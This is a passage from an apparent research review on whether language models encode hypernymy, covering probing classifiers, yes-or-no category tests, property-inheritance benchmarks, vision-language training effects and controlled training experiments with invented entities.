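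distance(robin, animal) = depth(robin) − depth(animal)

For words on different branches, such as *robin* and *oak*, the path goes up the tree and back down, so the distance is larger than the difference in depth.

Their probe rotates BERT's vectors with a matrix **V** and then stretches or shrinks each dimension by a learned amount **d**. It tries to make the squared distance between two transformed vectors match the number of steps in WordNet:

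distance(i, j) ≈ ‖**d** ⊙ **V**ᵀ(**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ)‖²

Here **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ are the BERT vectors of two words in the same sentence, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The probe predicts depth in the same way, using the length of a single transformed vector. At the best layers, its rankings correlated at 0.88 with the true depths and 0.80 with the true distances. For randomly generated trees, the correlations were about 0.13 and 0.22, even on the training data, which suggests that the probe did not simply memorise arbitrary structures. The probe needed 19 of BERT's 1,024 dimensions for depth and 263 for distance.

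Information about how general a word is therefore seems to be compact and easy to extract, in keeping with Klubička and Kelleher's result for static vectors, while information about its branch is more spread out. It is less clear whether the probe would work for new words. The training and test sets contain different sentences but share common nouns, and a word's depth in WordNet is much the same each time, so the probe could have learned the depths of many common nouns individually.

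Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, compared nine kinds of model, from word2vec to BERT, GPT-2 and T5. Each test used all six ordered pairs of a word, one of its hypernyms and an unrelated word. Only one pair was true, and its reverse counted as false, so the classifier had to get the direction right. F-scores ran from 0.77 for word2vec to 0.84 for a version of RoBERTa. The gap is small, and static vectors evidently already contained much of what the classifier needed.

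They then used the classifier's judgements to rebuild a part of WordNet with 46 entries. BERT came closest, but its tree needed an average of 49 edits to match the original, compared with 59 for word2vec. The reconstructions looked right in the main categories but wrong in the finer divisions. Most models also did worse on more specific concepts, and all did poorly on names of taxonomic groups, where GPT-2's F-score fell to 0.30.

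The two studies reached different conclusions about how easily the hierarchy can be extracted. Limisiewicz and Mareček needed only a rotation and a rescaling to do so, but Aspillaga and colleagues report that such linear methods could not recover WordNet's structure, so they used a network with a hidden layer. The studies tested different words under different conditions, so both may be right about their own data.

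### Transitive pairs

Lin and Ng (2022), in *Does BERT Know that the IS-A Relation Is Transitive?*, tested whether BERT's vectors reflect the transitivity of hypernymy. They took 1,665 chains of three words from WordNet, each with an example sentence, and used a classifier that needs no training. It gives each new pair of words the label of the labelled pair whose joined vectors are closest to its own. The classifier was right on 72.6% of all pairs and 65.2% of the true pairs, which implies about 80% on the false ones.

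The classifier accepted 66.2% of the indirect pairs (robin–animal), and 82.4% of those for which it had accepted both links in the chain (robin–bird and bird–animal). Because the second figure is below 100%, Lin and Ng conclude that BERT does not always make logically consistent predictions.

The rise is also weak evidence that BERT's vectors contain anything transitive. A classifier could give the first word a score s for how specific it looks and the second word a score g for how general it looks, and accept a pair if the total exceeds a threshold t. If it accepts bird–animal, then s(bird) + g(animal) > t. *Robin* is more specific than *bird*, so s(robin) should be at least as high, and the classifier will then accept robin–animal without comparing the two words. It could accept robin–vehicle for the same reason. Lin and Ng's method is close to this, because the squared distance between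 two pairs of joined vectors is the squared distance between the first words plus the squared distance between the second words. Their false pairs came from random places in the hierarchy, so judging specificity and generality would be enough to reject many of them.

Training on indirect pairs is another problem. Lin and Ng's labelled examples contained complete chains, and Aspillaga and colleagues also trained on both direct and indirect hypernyms. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, point out that this leaks transitivity, the property under test, into the training data. A classifier trained on robin–bird, bird–animal and robin–animal may accept other indirect pairs because of that training rather than because of how the model arranges its vectors. To avoid the leak, researchers have to train only on direct pairs and keep every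 indirect pair for the test.

### A stricter test on three kinds of model

Cao and Yamada's team designed its 2026 experiment to close these loopholes. The words come from SemCor, a set of 352 articles in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word, so the intended sense of an ambiguous noun is known. The team removed pairs of words that occur in the same sentence or share a base form, and the reversed copy of any pair. No noun in the test appeared in training, even in another form, so *bodies* could not be in the test if *body* was in training.

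Their classifier is bilinear, which means that its score depends on products of numbers from the two vectors. If **a** and **b** are the vectors of the two words, the score for a relation r is:

score(r) = **a**ᵀ**W**ᵣ**b**

**W**ᵣ is a table of learned weights, one for each combination of a number in **a** with a number in **b**. The classifier converts the scores into probabilities by dividing e^score(r) by its sum over all relations. Every part of the score involves both words, so the classifier cannot score each word separately and add the results, as Levy and colleagues' did. Swapping the words can also change the answer. For a given **a**, the formula defines a direction in the vector space and tests whether that word's hypernyms all lie on one side.

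The classifier chose among six relations (hypernymy, hyponymy, whole–part, part–whole, synonymy and antonymy) and a seventh class for unrelated words. The direct pairs produced about 2.7 million triplets of two words and a relation. A further 6.9 million triplets, all of them indirect hypernyms or hyponyms, were used only to test transitivity. These totals count every occurrence of a word in the text, and the direct hypernyms come from only 3,571 distinct pairs of meanings.

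The team compared a masked model (ModernBERT, 395 million parameters), an autoregressive one (Llama 3.1, 8 billion) and LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, which learns to restore hidden words using context on both sides. Static fastText vectors served as a baseline. To find out how much a classifier could achieve by learning only which relations are common, they trained another on random vectors and subtracted its score. The results for hypernymy were:

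| Model | Direct hypernyms | Right in both orders | Indirect hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (static) | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT (masked) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA (diffusion) | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 (autoregressive) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The first and third columns are F-scores. The second is the share of pairs for which the classifier gave, for example, "hypernym" for robin–bird and "hyponym" for bird–robin. Each value is the score minus the random-vector control's score. Before this subtraction, Llama's scores were 0.49, 0.25 and 0.55.

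These figures are low, although hypernymy and hyponymy did better than the other relations on the three measures taken together. Even for Llama, only a quarter of the direct hypernym pairs were classified correctly in both orders. Accuracy on indirect pairs also fell as the words got further apart. Llama stayed more than 0.10 above the control for words two to six steps apart, but dropped below it at nine steps.

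Cao and colleagues also tested whether the word itself or its context matters more. To remove the word, they hid it behind a mask token in ModernBERT and LLaDA, and in Llama they used the vector of the word before it. To remove the context, they altered the mechanism by which a model draws on other words, so that it either gave them all equal weight or ignored them. For direct hypernyms, the word mattered more in Llama, the autoregressive model, and the context mattered more in the other two. Llama's score fell by 0.17 without the word and by 0.06 without context, while ModernBERT's fell by 0.11 and 0.15 and LLaDA's by 0.12 and 0.17. For indirect hypernyms, the word mattered more in all three models, and removing the context raised Llama's score by 0.07.

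The team explains the results for the indirect pairs by arguing that distant words appear in dissimilar contexts. Words such as "in" and "contain" mark both *gym* and *building* as physical structures, but the sentences around *gym* and *object* have little in common. The method may partly explain the difference between the models. A hidden word in ModernBERT still has text on both sides, whereas Llama's substitute vector reflects only the text before the word, so Llama loses more information.

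Llama's lead may also come from its size or training data, which the team did not match across models. Its score here is far from the 75% that Diera and Scherp report for the same model. The two studies use different measures, and Cao and colleagues used the final layer, while Diera and Scherp chose the best one. Putting the words in separate sentences probably also matters, because it prevents the model from relating them before the classifier does.

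### How hierarchies are laid out in vector spaces

Some researchers describe the arrangement of the vectors directly. In 2024 Park and co-workers proposed that a model has a direction for each category, and that moving a vector along it makes the model more likely to express that category without affecting unrelated matters. Moving from *bird* to *fish* should change the kind of animal but not whether the word names an animal. It follows that whatever separates birds from other animals should be at right angles to the animal direction:

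**bird** = **animal** + **r**, where **animal** · **r** = 0

On this account the geometry exists because it is useful to the model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* offers a simpler origin. Its starting point is a table that compares how often words i and j occur near each other (Pᵢⱼ) with what chance would predict from their separate frequencies (PᵢPⱼ):

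Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Word2vec's vectors can be calculated from this table. The table's values fall roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet. For a set of words about organisms, the fitted curve is 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × steps), so each additional step reduces the value by about 71%.

The paper proves that if the values depend only on the number of steps and the tree is regular, the main directions along which the vectors vary (their principal components) reproduce the hierarchy from the top down. The first component reflects only depth. The next separates the two largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They come in this order because a split near the top divides more words. With the fitted curve and just seven words (*organism*, *plant*, *animal*, *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and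 *fish*), the vectors vary about one and a half times as much along the plant–animal split as along the bird–fish split.

Word2vec vectors show this pattern, and so do the vectors that Google's Gemma, a two-billion-parameter autoregressive model, uses to score possible next words. The theory is idealised, since WordNet's branches are uneven, and its tests use small symmetrical subtrees and words with only one meaning within the set. But it could explain why static vectors do so well on many of the tests in this section, and why generality is so easy to extract.

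*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines how a model might get from one level of a hierarchy to the next. It fits a linear formula that converts an item's vector at an earlier layer into its parent's vector at a later layer, such as from *Tokyo* to *Japan* in the phrase "Tokyo is part of". This is a hierarchy of places rather than kinds, but the method is also relevant to hypernymy. The paper distinguishes the ability to recover or change an item's parent with a formula from the stricter requirement that a change fit the rest of the hierarchy.

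### A relation that a classifier can read may go unused

A classifier may find information in a model's representations that the model does not use when it predicts words. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change that information and see whether the predictions change, as Lasri and colleagues did with grammatical number.

Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoders to break the models' vectors into features and selected those the classifier relied on most, up to 1% of the 32,768 available. Adding the hypernymy features to the vectors of unrelated pairs made the classifier favour hypernymy, but removing them from true hypernym pairs had much less effect. The information seems to be spread over many features, so some of it remains when these are removed. Hyponymy was easier to suppress. These effects were reliable only in Llama. Diera and Scherp measured them on the classifier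 and make no claim about the words Llama produces.

A classifier's failure is just as hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 scored poorly on Cao and colleagues' test, yet a version of Llama 3 did almost perfectly on Hanna and colleagues' "Roses are a type of ___" prompts. A model can produce a category by combining a noun with the words "a type of" as it processes the prompt, using associations stored in its parameters. The vector of *rose* in an unrelated sentence may not contain the answer in a form that a linear classifier can detect. Familiar nouns also make the prompt test easier. Words left out of the classifier's training may still have appeared in the language model's training data, so even a high score on them would not show that the model can categorize a noun whose category was never stated in that data.

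## Yes-or-no questions and inherited properties in autoregressive models

Someone who completes "A cat is a ___" with "pet" may still know that a cat is a feline. A yes-or-no question such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?" avoids this problem by supplying the category and asking only whether it applies. It also puts both words into one prompt, so the model can relate them before it answers. The strictest classifier experiments prevented this. Other tests check whether a model can use the relation, for instance by giving it a new fact about birds and asking whether the fact holds for robins.

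### One true category and four false ones

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, built a yes-or-no test called TAXOMPS (Taxonomic Minimal Pairs). It contains 276 true pairs from WordNet, each with one question about the right category and four about wrong ones, such as "Is it true that a cat is a vehicle?", for 1,380 questions in total. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers all five questions correctly. A model that agrees with everything would score zero, and one that answers at random would get credit for one pair in 32.

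They gave the test to seven text-only models, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen and Vicuna with seven or eight billion parameters, and to a version of each that developers had trained further on images. They present the scores in a chart without listing the numbers. Most models did well, and each text-only model did about as well as its vision-trained version, except for the basic version of Llama 3.1.

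These results suggest that models of this size can tell the right category for an everyday noun from an unrelated one, but the questions don't fully test hypernymy. *Cat* is more closely associated with *feline* than with *vehicle*, so a model could answer many questions correctly by accepting any category that seems related. The specific word also comes first in every question, so the test doesn't penalize a model that would accept "A feline is a cat", a kind of reversal BERT sometimes made.

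### Do models confirm the categories they name?

If a model has one store of information about categories, it should accept the categories it names. Researchers call the mismatch between what a model produces and what it accepts the generator–validator gap. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports mismatches in both directions in the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. The model's most likely next word after "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it answered no when asked whether olives are fruit. It agreed that a poodle is a mammal, but "mammal" was a fairly unlikely ending for "A poodle is a kind of".

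They measured the gap over a large set of pairs, half of them true (such as bee–insect) and half false. Each pair gets two scores:

naming score = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

judging score = ln(P(yes) ÷ P(no))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the first token of the category after "A bee is a kind of". The two scores should rise and fall together, and for Gemma 2 their correlation was 0.764, where 1 is perfect. Much of that comes from the easy distinction between true and false pairs, on which naming and judging mostly agree. The correlation was 0.548 within the true pairs and 0.451 within the false ones.

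Gemma 2 was much better at judging whether a category was correct than at naming the category itself. In judging, it scored a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one 97% of the time. In naming, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.194, about what it would get if the right word always came fifth.

The researchers then trained the model to bring its two scores into line. They took two pairs at a time and adjusted the model so that the pair with the higher naming probability also got the higher probability of "yes". If u₁ is the logarithm of that "yes" probability for the pair that should rank higher, and u₂ the one for the other pair, training reduces:

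loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₂)))

This loss is close to zero when u₁ is far above u₂ and grows when the order is wrong. The correlations before and after were:

| Test pairs | All pairs | True pairs | False pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection, before training | 0.764 | 0.548 | 0.451 |
| Random selection, after training | 0.942 | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| No words shared with training, before | 0.759 | 0.530 | 0.325 |
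| No words shared with training, after | 0.933 | 0.855 | 0.869 |

The training used only the model's own rankings and gave it no new facts about categories, but the effect carried over to words outside the training set. So the mismatch seems to come mostly from how the model turns its information into an answer, and less from gaps in its information about particular words. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, though. After training, the chance of ranking a true pair above a false one fell from 97.0% to 93.5%, and the model was hardly better at naming the right category.

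Some disagreement between naming and judging is reasonable. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model should answer "helium" much more often than "oganesson", but it should confirm both. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how to allow for this. Let V be the probability that a model gives to an answer being right. Then:

P(names it when asked for a right answer) = V × c

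P(names it when asked for a wrong answer) = (1 − V) × c′

Here c is how likely the model is to pick this answer from those it treats as right, and c′ is how likely it is to pick it from those it treats as wrong. Both depend on how common the word is. If they are about equal, dividing the first line by the second cancels them and leaves V ÷ (1 − V), the odds the model should give to "yes". The researchers cannot check that c and c′ are equal, but the correction can still be useful.

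They tried it on category membership, in the opposite direction from most tests. The model had to complete "An example of a bird is a ___" for ten categories from Rosch's experiments, and GPT-5 supplied the false members. For the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the results were:

| Naming score | Chance of ranking a true member above a false one (%) | Correlation with judging |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 66.9 | 0.315 |
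| Corrected by the word's overall probability | 77.7 | 0.500 |
| Corrected by its probability as a wrong answer | 81.2 | 0.480 |
| Corrected, after training to align the two | 92.5 | 0.738 |

Correcting for frequency raises the correlation from about 0.3 to about 0.5, so a fair part of the apparent inconsistency is a preference for common words, and the rest looks like real inconsistency. Qwen 3.5, the newest model tested in this section, began a little lower, at 73.5% and 0.429 with the correction, and reached 88.2% and 0.694 after training. It has nine billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and larger models may well be more consistent.

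*The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (2025) examines the relation between wholes and parts. It reports several cases in which models failed to recognise parts that they had generated themselves, so judging is not always easier than generating. The same models did better when the researchers compared the probabilities of plain sentences than when they asked questions in a prompt. A wrong yes-or-no answer can therefore reflect difficulty with the question more than missing knowledge.

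### How a frequency rule can pass for hypernymy

Word frequency can also distort models' judgements. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* tests whether models can tell that one statement follows from another, looking only at verbs. Hypernymy creates many such inferences. For example, "Ann whispered to Ben" implies "Ann talked to Ben". Among verb pairs in WordNet, the more general verbs were about three times as common on average as the more specific ones, with frequencies of 12.18 and 4.13 (both multiplied by 1,000).

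A model could exploit this by accepting an inference whenever the second verb is the more common one. To check, the researchers split a standard set of inferences in two. In one half this rule gives the right answer, and in the other it gives the wrong one. They scored models by the area under the curve, which measures how well a model's confidence separates valid from invalid inferences. They also trained each model on further examples of inference and repeated the test:

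| Model | Rule right | Rule wrong | Rule right, after training | Rule wrong, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek, 8 billion | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Every model did worse when word frequency favored the wrong answer, and before the extra training the largest model's performance dropped the most. The extra training helped the three smaller models a great deal when frequency favored the right answer, but barely or not at all when it didn't. This is probably because, in the valid training examples, the verb in the conclusion was almost six times as common as the verb in the premise, so the models could improve just by relying on frequency.

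The models must be using more than frequency, or their scores would have collapsed where the rule fails. The two halves may also differ in difficulty, since the researchers did not match them on this, and a valid inference to a rarer verb may be less familiar.

Bott and colleagues found that the same shortcut often works for nouns. A model with only a rough measure of which words are related and which are common could accept "An x is a y" whenever y is related to x and more common. It would accept "A robin is a bird" and reject both "A robin is a vehicle" and "A bird is a robin", so on these three questions it would seem to have learned the relation and its direction. But it would also accept "A saddle is a horse" and reject "A cat is a feline", because *feline* is rarer than *cat*. A good test needs items like the last two. TAXOMPS includes general words that are rarer than the specific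 ones, such as *feline*, so frequency alone cannot explain the good scores, though relatedness may explain many of them.

### Invented animals with real properties

Hypernymy can also be tested by checking whether a model draws the right conclusions from it. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested property inheritance in 22 models, from small masked models such as BERT to GPT-J, an autoregressive model with six billion parameters. They began with properties that 123 people had listed for everyday things. People rarely mention obvious properties, and they had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so the researchers used a version with the gaps filled by hand. It covers 521 things and 3,645 properties.

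For each property, they paired something that has it with things that lack it. For "has striped patterns", the zebra's partners were the horse, which is close to it in WordNet; the deer, which shares many of its listed properties; the giraffe, whose name occurs in similar contexts; and the bat, a random choice. A model is right if it gives the property a higher probability after the right animal:

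P("can fly" | "A robin") > P("can fly" | "A penguin")

Models did well against random partners, but accuracy dropped by up to 25 percentage points when the partner was similar. GPT-J, the best model, got all four comparisons right for 53% of items, compared with about 6% expected from guessing.

The researchers then introduced invented animals. The model reads that a wug is a robin and has to work out that a wug can fly. In the hardest versions, a second invented animal appears as a distraction. The average accuracy of the 22 models on the animal items, where guessing gives 50%, was:

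| What the model reads | What it must prefer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the animal's name | A robin can fly, not a penguin | 67.1 |
| A wug is a robin (or a penguin). | The wug can fly if it is a robin | 68.9 |
| A dax is a penguin. A wug is a robin. | The wug can fly, not the dax | 59.2 |
| A wug is a robin. A dax is a penguin. | The wug can fly, not the dax | 47.2 |

Invented animals did not lower the models' accuracy as long as there was only one. A sentence such as "A wug can fly" is unlikely to be in the training text, so the models were doing more than recalling whole sentences. But they may have relied on association, because *robin* is the only informative word in the prompt and it goes with flying. Some of the correct answers are also suspect, because a model still got the wug right 41.3% of the time on items where it had wrongly preferred "A penguin can fly" to "A robin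 can fly". That implies roughly 82% on the remaining items, though, so the models' answers about wugs did mostly follow from their answers about robins.

The distracting sentence lowered accuracy the most. Autoregressive models did much worse when it came just before the question than when it came earlier, and this effect grew with model size. On items for which it had the underlying fact right, GPT-J fell to 26 points below chance, choosing the wrong animal about three times out of four. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance on a smaller set of these items. Masked models got worse too, but the position of the distraction made no consistent difference for them.

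A score so far below chance suggests a consistent wrong rule. A model that always gave the property to the animal mentioned last would be right every time when the distraction comes first and wrong every time when it comes second. The larger autoregressive models seem to have leaned towards this rule. Misra and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial cues more than on reasoning about categories. But the models may instead have failed to keep track of which invented name goes with which animal. The prompt states that a wug is a robin, so a model doesn't need to find any hypernym, and it could fail the task while having a good grasp of what robins and penguins are.

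The result does not depend much on the choice of words. The models made the same choice 80% of the time with other invented names, and 90% of the time with "is a type of" in place of "is a". However, the models received no instructions or worked examples, and unlike later chat models, none of the 22 was trained to follow instructions. The researchers also did not test whether the same distraction misleads people.

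### Real animals with invented properties

COMPS pairs invented animals with real properties, so a model can still use what it has read about robins and flying. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) instead paired real animals with invented properties, asking questions such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" Since "daxable" means nothing, only the relation between *bird* and *robin* can help the model answer.

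They wanted to find out whether a model answers by extending the property to every member of the category or to whatever resembles the category. People do some of both. In a 1998 study, the psychologist Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, though they agreed that both are birds.

The test has 2,016 true pairs in 44 categories and the same number of false ones. In half of the false pairs the two concepts are very similar, and in the other half they are very dissimilar. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, with vectors for word meanings and with vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. On the second measure, a bee (0.92) is closer to *bird* than a penguin is (0.82). A model that relied only on similarity, if told that birds are daxable, would be more likely to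 say the same of bees than of penguins.

Four models trained to follow instructions, from the Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 families and with two to nine billion parameters, answered 79% to 90% of the questions correctly, against 50% for guessing. On average, they leaned towards yes for members of the category, including untypical ones, and towards no for non-members, including similar ones. The exception was Llama 3, which tended to accept non-members that people see as similar. When the question was about a different property, such as whether robins "have feps" given that birds are daxable, the models correctly said no 83% to 98% of the time.

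The models still gave yes a higher probability when the two nouns were more alike. The rank correlation was 0.26 to 0.42 when similarity was based on word meanings and 0.59 to 0.68 when it was based on human judgements. These correlations probably overstate the effect of similarity, because they cover true and false pairs together. Members of a category resemble it more than non-members do, so a model that judged only by category membership would also show a positive correlation. The problem is worse for the measure based on human judgements, because the researchers built the vector for *bird* by averaging the vectors of the birds.

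Their other experiment changed the models from the inside. They searched for a part of the model's internal vectors that holds the answer to "Is B a kind of A?", and then copied that part from one question into another. If a question about fruit and puppies receives the part from a question about birds and robins, the model's answer should change from no to yes. It changed as expected in 80% to 90% of cases, and the best place for the swap was near the end of the second noun, in the middle layers. The researchers then tried the same swap only on difficult pairs, meaning members that do not resemble their category and non-members that do:

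| Model | All kinds of pair (%) | Difficult pairs only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 80 | 63 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 83 | 65 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 80 | 63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 85 | 67 |

These figures use the human-based measure of similarity. When similarity was measured from word meanings, the drop was only three to five points. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models do not separate category membership from similarity, because the part of the vectors that determines the answer encodes both. That makes the models less systematic than a dictionary, but perhaps no less systematic than people, since Sloman did not ask about things outside the category, such as bats.

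The wording also makes some of the answers scored as errors reasonable. "Birds are daxable" is a generic statement, which allows exceptions, so answering no for penguins does not contradict it. When Qin and colleagues later reused these questions, they wrote "all birds" to make the inference strict, and accuracy rose significantly.

### What training on images changes

Qin and colleagues wanted to know why a model might pass a direct test such as TAXOMPS but do badly when it needs the same categories for another task. They built TaxonomiGQA from an existing set of questions about photographs. A program turned each picture into a written description, so that no model needed to see it, and then replaced nouns in the questions with more general ones. If the description mentions a dog on a surfboard, the question may ask whether there are any mammals in the scene. As in TAXOMPS, each question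 comes with four others in which a wrong word replaces the noun, and the model has to get all five right. The dataset has 148,020 questions and covers 1,342 scenes.

In six of the seven pairs, the vision-trained model did better than its text-only counterpart, although the task involves only text. The researchers checked whether the vision-trained models had already seen the original questions. These models answered 89% to 99% of the original questions correctly with the description, but only 49% to 60% without it, which is little better than guessing.

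The questions about invented properties gave a similar result. Qin and colleagues report these scores, where 0.50 is what a model gets by always giving the same answer:

| Text-only model | Score | Vision-trained version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.50 | MLlama 3.2 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.51 | MLlama 3.2 Instruct | 0.50 |
| Mistral Instruct | 0.69 | LLaVA-NeXT | 0.78 |
| Qwen2 | 0.60 | Molmo | 0.81 |
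| Qwen2 Instruct | 0.84 | LLaVA-OneVision | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.78 | Qwen2.5-VL Instruct | 0.83 |
| Vicuna | 0.50 | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.74 |

Five of the seven vision-trained models did clearly better. Images don't explain all of the improvement, because Molmo was also trained to follow instructions and the version of Qwen2 it came from was not. The earlier study compared its four models with versions that lacked instruction training and found that this training helps by itself. The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. The same version of Mistral got 69% here but 80% to 84% in the earlier study, which used almost the same questions. A score near 50% can mean that a model handled the task incorrectly, so it is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept of a bird.

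Qin and colleagues considered two explanations for the advantage. Training on images might change what a model knows about categories, or it might only help the model apply that knowledge. Three results are evidence against a change in knowledge. The paired models did about equally well on TAXOMPS. Their internal vectors arranged words in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the two versions, and matched WordNet equally well (0.38 to 0.43). The vectors of words and their hypernyms were also no closer together in the vision-trained models.

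For the other hypothesis, the researchers examined how the Qwen2.5 pair, which had shown the largest advantage, processes whole questions. They reduced each question's vector to two numbers and tried to use a straight line to separate questions with a true hypernym from those with a wrong category. The project's website, *Vision and Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge*, gives an error of 0.36 for the vision-trained model and 0.52 for the text-only one, so the vision-trained model distinguishes the two kinds of question more clearly when working on a task. This evidence is only a correlation from one pair of models. A related analysis gave much weaker results when the researchers averaged over the four wrong categories instead of using only the most similar one.

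It is less clear why images would help. The vision-trained Qwen2.5 was more accurate on pairs that look alike, such as horses and other equines (coefficient 0.52, standard error 0.19). In the text-only version, the link between visual similarity and accuracy was weaker and could be due to chance (0.23, standard error 0.17). The difference between the two coefficients may also be due to chance.

In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite question, whether categories that a model learned from text carry over to pictures. They connected a language model to an image-processing network, left both unchanged and trained only the link between them. They then removed more and more of the training examples that named an object's hypernym, until none remained for the categories they were testing. The combined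 model could still name the hypernyms of objects in pictures.

The link had learned only to connect a picture with something like the word *robin*, so "bird" must have come from the language model. When the researchers scrambled which labels went with which images, the transfer occurred only if the images within each category still looked alike. The experiment controls the link's training data but not the language model's.

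## Training experiments with controlled facts

Phrase counts cannot show whether a model has recalled a category or inferred it, because nobody can be sure what else the model was trained on. To separate the two, researchers must control the training text. They add a set of facts to it, leave one out, and test whether the model can infer the missing fact.

An early attempt used BERT and real animals. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, trained a new copy of BERT and saved it at 20 points along the way. At each point they slipped general statements such as "A bird can fly" into the training text, let the model adjust its parameters once, and measured the effect on related sentences:

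change = ln P(after the adjustment) − ln P(before it)

If BERT infers that robins have the properties of birds, the adjustment should raise "fly" more than a property of another category as the ending of "A robin can ___." Late in training, it raised both equally. Throughout the second half of training, it even raised "fish" more than "bird" as the ending of "A robin is a ___." Porada and colleagues conclude that BERT picks up such facts from surface co-occurrence.

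A single adjustment gives the model little evidence, however. "Birds can fly" also does not imply that robins are birds, so a sound reasoner need not have changed its confidence in that claim. BERT's earlier training had also included plenty of text about robins. After further training on true and false examples, the same model judged such inferences with 89% accuracy, even for animals not in those examples.

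### Eight invented entities in a hidden tree

Sobotka and colleagues invented every word so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in earlier training. Their small world has eight entities with names such as *bisder* and *ruper*, which come from a program that generates pronounceable non-words. Each property is a verb with an adverb, as in "bisder chubbles bragely".

The eight entities are the ends of a tree that splits in two at each of three levels, so they form four pairs and two groups of four. With real-world entities, dog and cat would be a pair, in a group with two other animals, and rose and tulip would be in the other group. Each branching point has two properties that all the entities below it share. An entity therefore shares six properties with its partner, four with each member of the other pair in its group, and two with each entity in the other group. No sentence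 mentions a pair or a group, so a model can learn the tree only from which entities share properties.

*Bisder* also has a private property, which is never attributed to its partner, *ruper*, in the text. Each of the six entities outside that pair has a private property too, as a control. The world contains 55 facts, 48 about shared properties and seven about private ones.

The researchers phrased the facts with 30 sentence patterns, such as "Research confirms that …", and mixed them into the training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model resumed from a point partway through its original training and continued on the ordinary text that would have come next. For 5,000 steps, every batch of 32 text sequences included four with the invented facts, about 2% to 4% of the tokens. The models then trained for another 5,000 steps on ordinary text alone.

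The test is whether a model extends the private property of *bisder* to *ruper*. The model reads "ruper chubbles", and the researchers compare the probability of "bragely" with the probabilities of the six control adverbs. The verb is the same for all of them, and all the adverbs have the same number of tokens, so none has a head start. The score, which they call the induction advantage, is:

advantage = average over prompts of [ ln P(held-back property) − (ln P(c₁) + … + ln P(c₆)) ÷ 6 ]

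Here c₁ to c₆ are the control properties. The average is over 12 sentence patterns, ten of which did not appear in training. Suppose that in one prompt the model gives "bragely" a probability of 0.04, three controls 0.01 each, and the other three 0.0025 each. The log probability of "bragely" is −3.22 and the average log probability of the controls is −5.30, so the advantage is 2.08. This means the partner's property is about eight times as probable as a typical property from outside the pair (e^2.08 ≈ 8). An advantage of zero would mean that the two are equally probable.

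### What made the property spread

In both the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the probabilities of three kinds of facts rose during training and then separated. Facts the models had read ended highest, followed by the partner's held-back property and then the properties of more distant entities. A rerun without the shared properties erased the difference between the last two. *Ruper* and *bisder* then had nothing in common, so the models had no reason to treat them as a pair. This control is the strongest part of the study because it rules out explanations based on the sound of the names or quirks of the prompts.

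The result also held when the invented facts were much scarcer, making up only about 0.1% of the tokens in batches as large as those in Pythia's original training. The three probabilities kept the same order, although they were lower and separated more slowly.

The models' internal vectors also reflect the tree. The researchers took each entity's vector from a middle layer and applied a standard clustering method, which joins the eight entities into pairs, the pairs into fours and the fours into one group. The result matched the true tree perfectly for OLMo 2 and almost perfectly for Pythia. The same method did not recover the tree before the models were trained on the invented facts. Because the method always produces a balanced tree, the evidence is in how the names are arranged, and only one of the 315 possible arrangements is correct. Co-occurrence alone may explain the match, as it does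 for word2vec vectors in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*.

Once the invented sentences stopped appearing in training, the models forgot both the facts and the pattern of generalisation within a few hundred steps. In another experiment, the models learned a second tree that regrouped the same eight names. They gradually lost the first grouping and learned the second less well than models that had never seen the first.

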